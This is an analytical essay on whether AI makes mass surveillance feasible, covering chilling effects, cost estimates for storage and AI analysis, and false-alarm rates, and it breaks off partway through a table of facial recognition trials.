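Several readers of Schneier's blog doubted that enforcement would be so even. One expected the state to keep a list of people it never prosecutes and another of people it pursues for every slip. Another pointed out that unpredictable penalties shape behavior better than penalties that are certain and immediate. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) supports these readers with a legal argument. It explains that American police may arrest people for offences as small as jaywalking and then search them, and that pervasive cameras could supply grounds for arresting almost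 everybody. Fining every jaywalker would anger most voters, so a government would provoke far less anger by keeping the footage and using it only against its critics.

Schneier and Penney worry less about fines than about chilling effects such as self-censorship, in which fear of the consequences holds people back. The term comes from American court cases of the 1950s about anti-communist laws. In his book *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney names four things that strengthen the effect and add to one another: being watched, not knowing the rules or who holds the data, feeling personally singled out, and facing someone with power. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), he gives the example of American immigration officers who tell a protester that she is now in a database of protesters. The remark involves all four, even if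 the database does not exist.

They argue that when surveillance stops the first people from experimenting with illegal behavior, it also stops the change in morals that might have followed. Same-sex relationships and marijuana were once both illegal and, to most people, immoral. Later many people thought them moral while they were still illegal, and finally the law changed too. In their account, opinion shifted only because some people had broken the law, found that it did no harm, and formed a visible counterculture. Schneier told Malwarebytes that marijuana would never have been legalized if the authorities had caught everyone who tried it in the 1950s.

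The argument is persuasive for private conduct that harms nobody, where experience is the main evidence, but it doesn't cover every kind of progress. Women won the vote without first voting in secret, and people in one country can learn from another where the forbidden thing is legal. Strict enforcement can also hasten a law's repeal, since people may tolerate a rule enforced against one offender in a thousand but not against all of them. Schneier and Penney write that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills experiments. Their examples support the weaker claim that some changes would come later and others not at all.

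### Evidence on chilling effects

In 2016, Penney tested whether surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive subjects. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, which came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before that month to 2.25 million after it. A statistical model that allows for the earlier trend puts the immediate drop at about a third.

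Whether the drop lasted depends on whether the page on Hamas is included. Views of that page rose sharply during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. With the page included, readership fell in June 2013 and then grew slowly again, much as before. Without it, readership fell immediately by just under 25 per cent and kept shrinking by about 26,000 views a month. Penney had good reason to leave the page out, since war evidently caused the spikes, but a lasting chilling effect is less certain than an immediate one.

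Penney had no true control group either, because the revelations reached everyone at once. Articles about American security forces, which readers have less reason to avoid, lost far fewer views, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*. But the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have sent extra readers to articles about terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would exaggerate the fall. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid such topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62, slightly on the unlikely side of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

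Other studies also suggest a chilling effect. Earlier researchers found a 5 per cent drop in Google searches for sensitive terms after June 2013. Penney and the legal scholar Danielle Citron found signs of a chill in searches and Wikipedia traffic after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Penney told Hendrix that the debate over whether chilling effects exist should now be over, and he is probably right. But reading less about dirty bombs is a much smaller change than giving up a love affair or never joining a movement, and none of these studies measured whether morals changed more slowly. Evidence from China is also thin. *Resilience under the chilling effect* points out that most research on online control there deals with censorship and not with the resulting chill.

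People may also react differently to being watched by a machine than by a person. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments. In one, 157 students on a video call came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. After three minutes, both groups were told they were not producing enough ideas. The students supposedly monitored by AI criticized the surveillance more and then did worse at a similar task. In another experiment, people who imagined working in a call center said they would be more inclined to resist monitoring by AI than by a person, though less so when its purpose was to help them improve.

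The result on resistance is evidence against the idea that people quietly conform, although criticizing a secret police is far riskier than criticizing an experiment. The worse performance supports Schneier and Penney's prediction that creativity will suffer.

Evidence on whether AI surveillance deters protest is mixed. Tokson cites early findings that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but women kept defying the rule. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that millions of Iranians demonstrated in January 2026 and that the government survived by killing large numbers of protesters.

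Penney's own theory also complicates the forecast. He argues that frightened people conform to the group they identify with, which may not be the mainstream, and he uses this to explain why threats can make extremist groups more extreme. By the same reasoning, surveillance might sometimes harden a counterculture instead of dissolving it.

### Fewer officials to refuse or to leak

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, is concerned more with how many officials a ruler needs than with how citizens feel. Anyone who wants to dominate a city or a country has always needed the support of many police officers. Automated cameras, analysis and robots reduce that number, and in the extreme case one person who controlled the system would need no human allies.

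Officers can also refuse orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. One spokeswoman seized a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated force would have followed its orders.

That example concerns armed force, but his point about whistleblowers applies directly to reading people's messages. The public learned what the National Security Agency was doing because Snowden worked inside the system and objected. If software did the work of most analysts, fewer people would be in a position to object. However, even a small staff could still include someone disloyal, and an agency would still need engineers who understood what the software was for.

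Tokson wants American courts to use the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, to check authoritarian rule as well as protect privacy. Police could search recorded video after someone had reported a crime, but only for places or people with an obvious connection to it. Courts or legislatures could also forbid AI systems to report crimes automatically. That would rule out the instant fines that Schneier and Penney predict. If the ban covered traffic offences, it would also rule out cameras like Queensland's, which detect drivers holding phones, and so make roads less safe.

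### Amodei's stronger version

Dario Amodei imagines an AI that goes beyond the records a state already holds. It would gain access to the world's electronic communications by breaking into computers, and he thinks it could probably break into any of them. It could also cover spoken conversations if a government built or took over enough recording devices. The government could then list everyone who disagreed with it on any issue, including people who had never said so. By comparing billions of conversations, the AI could find "pockets of disloyalty" as they formed, and the government could crush them before they grew.

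He assumes what he calls "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further.

Much of this scenario does not require more powerful AI, because existing models can transcribe, summarize and sort whatever a state has recorded. Freedom House's *Trump's Immigration Crackdown* reports that the Russian government already uses AI to search social media for criticism of the invasion of Ukraine and for calls to protest. In one of Amodei's own examples, which is technically modest, the United States government could record what people say to one another on street corners and use AI to infer most citizens' loyalties, with the number of microphones as the obstacle.

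Breaking into every computer, however, depends as much on having stronger AI than the defenders as on how capable that AI is. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei writes that defenders may be able to keep up with AI-led cyberattacks. He reconciles the two claims in a footnote, arguing that if one country has the most powerful AI in the world, the others will be unable to defend themselves. He also argues that countermeasures would require AI of comparable strength, which citizens would not have, so even a balance between rival powers would leave each free to repress its own population. Phone and software makers might give citizens some protection by using strong AI to repair their products, unless the government controlled those companies too.

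AI cannot recover an opinion that left no trace, however intelligent it becomes. It could use people's friends, reading and sudden silences to guess who disagrees but has never said so, and a government that didn't mind punishing some loyal citizens might find those guesses good enough.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and predicting that AI will soon be this powerful makes its product look good. Some of his proposals would also benefit the company. He would stop sales of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and he wants democracies to equip themselves with AI, which Anthropic supplies to American intelligence and defense agencies. However, he also names AI companies as a danger, while admitting that this is awkward for him to say. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limit on mass domestic surveillance in a dispute with the Pentagon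 (The Washington Times, 2026). Amodei's position at Anthropic is a good reason to be careful with the dates he predicts, but it has less bearing on whether recordings of street conversations would reveal people's loyalties.

### Laws and encryption

A company may hold a record that the state has no right to see. American police generally need a warrant to read someone's emails or listen to their calls, and a judge won't grant one for the whole population. Amodei accepts that the Fourth Amendment protects Americans against domestic mass surveillance, but doubts that it was designed for what AI makes possible. He thinks recording all conversations in public places would probably not be unconstitutional. The law had little need to forbid collecting so much talk because it was always difficult to use. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

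The state can also obtain data without a search. Schneier told Malwarebytes that the American government gets its data from companies that collect it on everyone, and Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* lists data brokers, firms that buy and sell personal information, among the dangers. Schneier is pessimistic about new rules, because "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance" and he sees no reason why spying would be different. That claim is too sweeping, since his own law journal article cites the European Union's data protection law of 2016, and he told Malwarebytes to look to Europe for change. Such laws protect nobody, however, in a country where the courts obey the ruler.

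End-to-end encryption protects messages without relying on a government's good will, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. An agency that copies a message in transit can often still learn who wrote to whom and when, which Schneier would call surveillance but not spying. When his interviewer remarked that Apple can't look at people's iMessages, Schneier answered that it was all economics, and that companies would read their customers' conversations once that became cheap and valuable enough. His argument works for Gmail, since Google can read the mail it stores, but not for messages to which the company has no key, unless the company changes its product.

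Spyware can get around encryption because a message has to appear in readable form on somebody's screen. Products from companies such as the Israeli NSO Group already let governments read messages on phones they have hacked. Hacking everyone's phone is a much larger task than hacking those of a few thousand journalists and opponents, and Amodei's AI hacker would have to be capable of it. A state with existing models could therefore read what people send through services that hold readable copies, but to read everything it would need either Amodei's AI or power over the firms that make the phones.

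### From a summary to usable knowledge

A government that could read every message might still misjudge its people. Anastasopoulos and Lian, two political scientists, accept that AI helps a state track people it already suspects, but they doubt that it can pick out dangerous people the state does not know about from millions of ordinary citizens. False alarms would outnumber real opponents, as they would in Bostrom's Panopticon, and checking each one would remove much of the speed that made AI attractive.

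People also evade surveillance by inventing slang, leaving their phones at home or moving from public posts to private chats, so a model trained on last month's conversations becomes outdated. Chinese demonstrators in November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. Schneier's remark about crude keyword searches is a partial reply, since a language model can often work out a code word from its context. People who speak only in code also find it hard to recruit strangers, which may be enough to satisfy a government.

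Officials also distort the data. Local officials have reason to hide trouble when the central government demands stability, and to exaggerate it when the government demands vigilance. In 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. The angry depositors would have looked infected to anyone reading the data in Beijing. Anastasopoulos and Lian fear that rulers will trust such data more because a computer produced it.

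They conclude that better AI cannot solve these problems. That is plausible when frightened citizens praise the government in every call, because the recordings contain little else. It is less convincing when the problem is dishonest officials. Beijing could have used AI to analyze the depositors' own calls and learn why they were angry, and a ruler who reads everyone's messages can also read those of local officials.

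## Estimates of what it would cost to watch everyone

Whether a government could make sense of everything it recorded matters only if it can afford to record and analyze that much. Three authors have estimated the cost. Villasenor priced the hard drives in 2011, Bostrom gave a price per person for a complete system in 2019, and Dwarkesh Patel priced the AI in March 2026. Their arithmetic is sound, with one exception, but their estimates are doubtful because of the prices they assumed and the costs they left out.

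### Hard drives in 2011

Villasenor started from the retail price of a three-terabyte hard drive, which in October 2011 was $160, or 5.3 cents a gigabyte. The price per gigabyte had fallen tenfold about every four years since the 1980s, and he assumed that this would continue.

Villasenor then worked out how much data a country produces. Seventy-five bits are enough to record where someone is to within about 15 feet. Recording a position every five minutes takes just under a megabyte a year for 105,120 positions, so a year of movements for a million people fits on about $50 worth of disk. For phone calls, he assumed that each person talks for an hour a day and that software compresses the sound to 20 kilobits per second, which gives 3.3 gigabytes, or 17 cents' worth of storage, per person per year. Video takes up far more space. A street camera that produces 3 megabits per second fills about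 11,800 gigabytes a year, which is why Chongqing's planned network would have been so expensive to archive.

The table compares his costs for 2011 and 2020 with what the same data would have cost at two later prices. The 2020 figure for locations follows from his trend, and the others are his own.

| One year of data | 2011 | Forecast for 2020 | At the November 2022 price | At the August 2026 price |
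|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte | 5.3 cents | 0.05 cents | 1.4 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Locations of 50 million people | $2,600 | $26 | $710 | $2,000 |
| All phone calls in Syria | $2.5 million | $25,000 | $710,000 | $2 million |
| Video from Chongqing's cameras | $300 million | $3 million | $85 million | $240 million |

The 2022 price comes from *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, in which the cloud storage company Backblaze lists what it paid for about 265,000 drives. It paid 11.4 cents a gigabyte in 2009, 3.3 cents in 2017 and 1.44 cents in November 2022. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes about 15 years instead of four. Villasenor's timing was unlucky, because a shortage of drives from Thailand began in the second half of 2011 and disrupted the market into 2013, but the shortage does not explain the slow fall over the following decade.

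The price of a 30-terabyte hard drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. The figures come from VDURA, which sells storage systems and so has some interest in how the market looks, but Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, also found that prices had doubled, and attributed this to demand from AI data centers. The two largest manufacturers have sold their output of data-center drives through 2027, and buyers without a long-term contract pay more than $1,216. After inflation, a gigabyte costs about half what it did when Villasenor wrote, although his trend implied that by now it would cost several thousand times less.

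The mistake hardly matters for calls and locations, because storing them was already cheap in 2011. In 2014 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the National Security Agency was recording virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keeping the recordings for up to 30 days. On Villasenor's assumptions, the drives to store a month of calls by 400,000 people would have cost less than $6,000. The agency was doing this within three years of his forecast, although he had expected authoritarian governments to record their own citizens rather than a democracy to record foreigners.

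The forecast for video was much less accurate. The cost of archiving footage from Chongqing's cameras was supposed to fall to $3 million a year, but two years after the forecast date it was still $85 million, or about $7 per resident. A rich government could afford that, but deleting video after 30 days would be much cheaper, because the city would need only a twelfth as many drives and could reuse them every month. The city would then lose most of what Villasenor called a "surveillance time machine", the ability to look back over months or years of a newly arrested protester's life.

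The drives are also a small part of the cost of an archive. In 2011 Amazon charged large customers 5.5 cents to store a gigabyte for one month, about as much as it cost to buy the disk space. At that rate, keeping one year of Chongqing's video for another year would have cost $3.9 billion. Amazon's price included electricity, computers, staff, spare copies and profit. A state could probably store the video for less, but not for the price of the drives alone. Villasenor acknowledged that someone would also have to collect the data and make it searchable. He expected commercial software to solve much of that problem, and this expectation has held up better than his price trend.

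### The $140 condition

Bostrom wrote that if the cost of the High-tech Panopticon fell to $140 per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 figure is a condition, not an estimate or a forecast. He thought the system might soon be affordable, but he gave no date and no list of parts, so readers can check only the arithmetic.

In 2019 the system would have cost less than 1 per cent of world output on one measure but not on another. The world had about 7.7 billion people, so at $140 each the total would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, which was about $88 trillion. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country, world output was about $135 trillion and the cost was 0.8 per cent of it.

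Market exchange rates are the better choice for most of this system, because India pays roughly the world price for camera chips and hard drives, even though local services are cheap there. Purchasing-power parity makes more sense for the salaries of the officers who would watch the suspicious feeds.

In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people and an output of roughly $123 trillion at market rates. The same $140 per person comes to $1.16 trillion, or slightly over 0.9 per cent of output, so the statement now seems to hold on both measures, but mostly because of inflation. What cost $140 in America in 2019 costs about $180 now, and at $180 per person the share is 1.2 per cent again.

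A single camera on each of Bostrom's freedom tags could use up the money quickly. If it sent 1 megabit per second, which Villasenor gives as the rate for a fairly sharp picture at five frames per second, it would send 3,900 gigabytes a year. The hard drives to store all of that would cost about $160 at the August 2026 price, more than the whole $140. The operators could delete nearly everything after a few days, but each tag would still have to transmit about 330 gigabytes a month, around 16 times what an average smartphone user uses. Cables could carry much of this from the fixed sensors that Bostrom imagines indoors, but someone would first have to pay to install the sensors in a few billion homes.

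Bostrom's suggestion that less crime would pay for the system is reasonable for the United States. The system would cost about $48 billion a year there, while state and local governments spend about $135 billion on police, and crime costs its victims much more. The suggestion does not hold worldwide, because a country that spends $10 per person on police cannot save $140 per person by needing fewer of them.

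### Patel's 100 million cameras

Patel estimated only the cost of working out what the pictures show, a step that Villasenor left to commercial software. AI companies bill by the token, a small unit of text or image. Patel assumed that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that a frame amounts to 1,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost 10 cents.

A year has 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames, which make 3.15 billion tokens and cost $315. Patel puts the number of cameras in the United States at 100 million, which brings the total to $31.5 billion a year, and he rounds this to $30 billion. He gives no source for the number of cameras, but it is consistent with a 2019 industry forecast of 85 million by 2021.

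The total is proportional to each of these inputs, so it depends heavily on the frame rate and the model. The next table gives the yearly cost for all 100 million cameras.

| How often the model looks | At $0.01 per million tokens | At $0.10 | At $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | $0.5 billion | $5.3 billion | $105 billion |
| Every ten seconds | $3.2 billion | $31.5 billion | $631 billion |
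| Every second | $31.5 billion | $315 billion | $6.3 trillion |

Patel put the price of a "pretty good" open model, one that anybody can download and run, at ten cents. OpenAI has charged the same for text and other input to its low-cost GPT-6 Luna since September 2026, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol costs $2 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The one-cent column shows the result if the price falls tenfold again.

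In the ten seconds between frames, a pedestrian covers about 14 meters, and two people can meet, exchange an envelope and part. Checking every second would miss much less but cost ten times as much. But most cameras point at an empty car park or a closed shop for most of the night, and simple software in the camera can detect movement and send nothing when the picture hasn't changed. If nine frames in ten show nothing new, the bill drops from $31.5 billion to about $3.2 billion, even if AI gets no cheaper.

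Patel also left out the cost of the model's output, which OpenAI bills separately at 50 cents per million tokens for GPT-6 Luna. A one-word verdict on each frame would add almost nothing, but a searchable description of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, would raise the total by half, to $47 billion.

Conversations are much cheaper to analyze than pictures. Someone who talks on the phone for an hour a day, as Villasenor assumed, hears and speaks perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. Reading a year of the transcripts would cost 44 cents at Patel's price, and producing them with software would cost another $18, assuming 5 cents per hour of speech. A government with access to the calls could therefore transcribe and read a person's conversations for a year for about 6 per cent of what it would pay to have AI check one camera every ten seconds over the same period.

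### How fast the price of AI is falling

Patel expects a given level of AI ability to become ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, his $30 billion estimate would fall to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028. Neither year has come yet, but there is already good evidence about the rate.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 13-fold a year on average, somewhat faster than Patel assumed. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

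The slower rate probably suits Patel's cameras better, because models could already describe a picture of a street and he had in mind a cheap open model, so much of the early drop in price had already happened. If the price falls 4.7-fold a year from March 2026, the cost would be $6.7 billion in 2027, $1.4 billion in 2028 and $300 million in 2029. Patel's forecast would be off by one year, but the cost would still become trivial for the federal government by 2030, as he predicted.

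Costs may fall more slowly than that. None of the five tests involved watching video. A model can cut the cost of answering an exam question by thinking for fewer tokens, but it has to process the whole video frame, however capable it is, unless the operator accepts a lower resolution. A reader, Nils Lehr, also pointed out in a comment on the article that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so some of the fall may come from investors' money rather than better technology.

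The prices that customers pay have fallen more slowly than the price of reaching a given test score. American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending (Roytburg 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). By late October the price had fallen 48 per cent from a February peak, equivalent to a two- to threefold fall per year (Phillips 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). A second index, from Silicon Data, fell 54 per cent in five months, or about sixfold a year.

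These averages measure something different from Epoch AI's figures. They fall when a business switches to a weaker model or reuses stored text at a discount, as AI agents do in long sessions. But they hardly fall when a business spends its savings on a better model at the old price, as businesses constantly do. Prices for a single type of model have fallen more steeply. A price table in VeitB's forum thread *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) shows that OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens on July 30. Less than two months later, OpenAI sold the better GPT-6 Luna for $0.10.

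Even if the price fell as slowly as Ramp's average, Patel's estimated cost would still fall to $300 million near the end of 2030. His conclusion holds at almost any rate of decline that the evidence supports, so a critic would do better to question other parts of his argument.

Hard drive prices give reason for caution, though, because Villasenor based his forecast on nearly three decades of steady decline, and commercial language models have existed for only about five years. Demand can also push the price up. Patel's cameras would send the models about 26 quadrillion tokens a month, while Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion a month across all its products. AI use has grown very quickly since then, but 26 quadrillion would still be a large order, and a government that suddenly needed that many tokens could not count on paying the list price.

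Patel's method also gives a rough price for the freedom tag. Analyzing one frame every ten seconds from a single camera would cost $315 a year, more than twice Bostrom's $140. Analyzing a frame every second from each of four cameras, as real-time policing would need, would cost $12,600. The price of AI would have to fall 90-fold to reach $140, which would take less than two years at Epoch AI's average rate and about three at the slower one. Even then, the analysis would use the whole $140, leaving nothing for the tags, the network or the officers.

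### What the camera bill leaves out

Most of the cameras in Patel's count belong to shops, offices, landlords and households. Many store their video only on a local recorder. Before AI can process the video, the government has to find the owner and buy, demand or otherwise obtain access. If it cost just $100 per camera to contact the owner and connect the equipment, the total would be $10 billion. That is a third of the first year's AI cost, and it would not fall tenfold the next year, because it would mostly pay for people's time.

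Transmitting still images takes relatively little bandwidth. A compressed frame of 100 kilobytes every ten seconds uses less than a tenth of the capacity that Villasenor allowed for a modest video stream. The cost grows quickly if the operators want continuous video or a replay of what happened just before an alert.

The cost of combining data from different cameras is harder to estimate. A note that a man in a red jacket crossed the street at 9:14 is of little use until software links him to a name and to the notes from the next camera. Cameras come from many manufacturers, their clocks are out of sync, and some are poorly aimed. Governments have often spent years and large sums connecting a few of their own databases, so connecting 100 million private cameras would be a formidable project even if the AI were free.

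The system would also need people to check its alerts and officers to act on them. The number of reviewers depends mainly on the false alarm rate. The United States already spends more than four times as much on state and local police as Patel's AI would cost in its first year. If AI prices fall as he expects, wages, cables and lawyers will soon make up nearly the whole cost of the system. By 2030 the analysis may well cost less than remodeling the White House, as he predicts, but knowing what happens in "every single nook and cranny" of the country would cost more, because few of those places have a camera.

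### What it cost to watch people with people

The older methods were far more expensive. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million people. That is one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 59 if informants are included. At the same ratio of employees, the United States would need a secret police of 1.9 million. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, including offices and equipment, the total would be $190 billion a year, six times Patel's estimate, not counting the informants.

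Even with all that labor, the Stasi did not watch everyone all the time. If the government used people to watch Patel's 100 million cameras, it might assign one person to every 20 screens. That would require five million people at any given moment, and about five times as many to cover nights, weekends and holidays. The total would be some 24 million people, or one in seven American workers, and at $50,000 each they would cost $1.2 trillion a year. By this comparison AI is already about 40 times cheaper, though human watchers would also see what happens between the frames that the AI analyzes.

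The comparison also makes cameras look like a better substitute for the Stasi than they are, because analyzing video replaces only some of the Stasi's work. Besides watching people, officers recruited a dissident's friends, searched flats and spread rumors that ruined careers and marriages. An informant could report what people said at the kitchen table and explain what they meant.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), by the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani, calculates what it costs American police to follow one suspect for one hour. A covert team of five officers in five cars costs $275 an hour. A satellite tracker hidden on the suspect's car costs $10 an hour over one day but 36 cents an hour over 28 days, because most of the expense is in installing it. Getting the location of the suspect's phone from the telephone company could cost as little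 as 4 cents an hour.

Over a full year, the team would cost $2.4 million and tracking the phone would cost $350, which is close to Patel's $315 for one camera. But the $350 was a fee police paid for one suspect at a time, and the phone company's own costs were much lower. Storing a year of one person's locations costs a small fraction of a cent, according to Villasenor's figures. The difference between the fee and the storage cost suggests how much cheaper it becomes to track one more person once a system tracks everybody.

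Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for judges, under which a new surveillance technique probably violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They built on a 2012 case, *United States v. Jones*, in which police had tracked a man's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote there that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police did not follow people for a month without a strong reason, because it took too many officers.

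### What a low price predicts

By the definition used here, Patel's scheme is already affordable. The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence, and a government that badly wanted to watch every camera could find another $31.5 billion. Further price falls would still matter because fewer people would have to agree. At today's price, Congress would have to vote for the money, and the public would probably hear about it. At a hundredth of that price, an agency might fit the $300 million into its existing budget, with a few legislators informed in secret. For a town with 1,000 cameras, the same fall would cut the price of the AI from $315,000, which a council would want to discuss, to about $3,000, which the police chief could approve alone.

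Prices also suggest the order in which surveillance will grow. Location data costs almost nothing to store, calls cost a little to store and somewhat more to transcribe, and video costs a lot at every step. Governments would probably collect everyone's locations and calls well before they analyze everyone's video, and would start video analysis in places where a few cameras record many people.

Even if a government can afford to watch everyone, surveillance may not keep its ruler in power. Syria was Villasenor's main example of a country that could afford to record every call, and its government also had a large and brutal secret police. Armed rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 after an offensive of less than two weeks.

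The law can restrict surveillance even when it remains cheap. For years, American police cheaply obtained people's past locations from phone companies. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that they generally need a warrant for a week or more of such records. Several federal agencies have since bought similar location data from brokers without a warrant.

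## Whether automated monitoring would be accurate enough

A system that watches everyone in order to find a few dangerous people will mostly flag harmless ones, even if it rarely makes a mistake. When the base rate, meaning the share of people who are dangerous, is very low, even a tiny fraction of the harmless people outnumbers all the dangerous ones. In an example from the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, reported by IT Brief Australia, 100,000 people pass through a station and a system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, raising 100 false alarms. If the crowd includes one wanted man and the system catches him, 100 of its 101 alarms are still wrong.

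### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

The problem is much worse with Bostrom's figures. If there are 8,000 plotters in the apocalyptic residual, one for every million people, and the system catches them all, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 people means that it also flags 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept that ratio, so a detector that is right about 99.99 per cent of harmless people would be only just good enough.

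The table shows how the ratio changes with the false alarm rate, and what happens if only one person in a billion is a plotter.

| False alarm rate per person | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter, at one plotter in a million | At one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
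| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

These figures are for a system that judges each person once, but a real-time system would judge people repeatedly. If it judged everyone once a day, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3.65 million per judgment would produce 800,000 false alarms a year. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 292 million, or 36,500 for every plotter. If it judged everyone every ten seconds, the interval in Patel's cost estimate, the rate would have to be about 1 in 32 billion to keep the total at 800,000 a year.

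False alarms would probably affect the same people repeatedly. Software that looks for bomb-making, for example, would keep flagging welders, pharmacists and fireworks enthusiasts. Fewer innocent people would be flagged than if the mistakes were random, but some would be flagged constantly. Officials could tell the system to ignore a welder they had already investigated, but it would then miss him if he later started to build a bomb.

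Repeated checks also give the system more chances to catch a real plotter. If preparations take 60 days and the software has a 5 per cent chance of detecting them on any one day, it will detect about 95 per cent of plotters in time. The operators could therefore set it to raise an alarm only on strong evidence and still catch most plotters, although this doesn't help with a weapon that takes two minutes to assemble.

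### Checking the alarms

In the High-tech Panopticon, human officers check what the software flags. If it flagged one in a thousand of the world's 8 billion people each day, and each case took five minutes to review, the 8 million reviews would take 667,000 hours a day, or the work of about 83,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends and holidays would raise that to about 135,000 officers. The Stasi employed about two-thirds as many people in East Germany alone, so at this rate a world authority could employ enough officers to review the alarms.

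The number of officers needed grows in proportion to the number of alarms, but it falls steeply if AI reviews the alarms first and dismisses most of them.

| People flagged each day | Officers on shift, if people review every case | Officers on shift, if AI dismisses 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 83,000 | 830 |
| Everyone, once | 83 million | 830,000 |

The AI review would be cheap. At Patel's price, analyzing five minutes of video at one frame per second costs 3 cents, so 8 million reviews a day would cost about $88 million a year. Bostrom's citizen juries would take far more labor. If 100 citizens watched each of the 8 million clips, one person in ten would have to watch a clip every day.

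Making the reviews accurate is much harder than staffing them. To end the year with 100 innocent people still flagged per plotter, the officers would have to clear all but about 2,200 of the 8 million people flagged each day, so they could make only one wrong decision in 3,650. They would also have to recognize real plotters despite rarely seeing one. If each plotter set off one alarm a year, about 22 of each day's 8 million cases would be real, and a typical officer would see one every 17 years.

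People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports add fake images of weapons to keep their screeners alert, and a monitoring station could do the same.

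Officers can also trust the software too much. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by British police inspectors on searches that compare a picture from an investigation with stored police photographs. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead that needed further checks before they acted on it. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the match that they took inappropriate action.

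A second AI model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each wrongly flag 1 person in 2,000 and their errors are independent, only 1 person in 4 million would be wrongly flagged by both, which would meet the daily target. But two models trained on the same pictures of bomb-making would probably both flag the welder.

### Faces in a crowd

Recent police trials of live facial recognition provide real error rates, though for an easier task than total surveillance. Software compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police are already looking for, and an officer checks any match against the person in the street.

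The table's Perth figures come from the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, and its Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The figures for London's streets combine data from the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* and from POST, the British Parliament's science office. The railway figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

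| Trial | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 300,000 |
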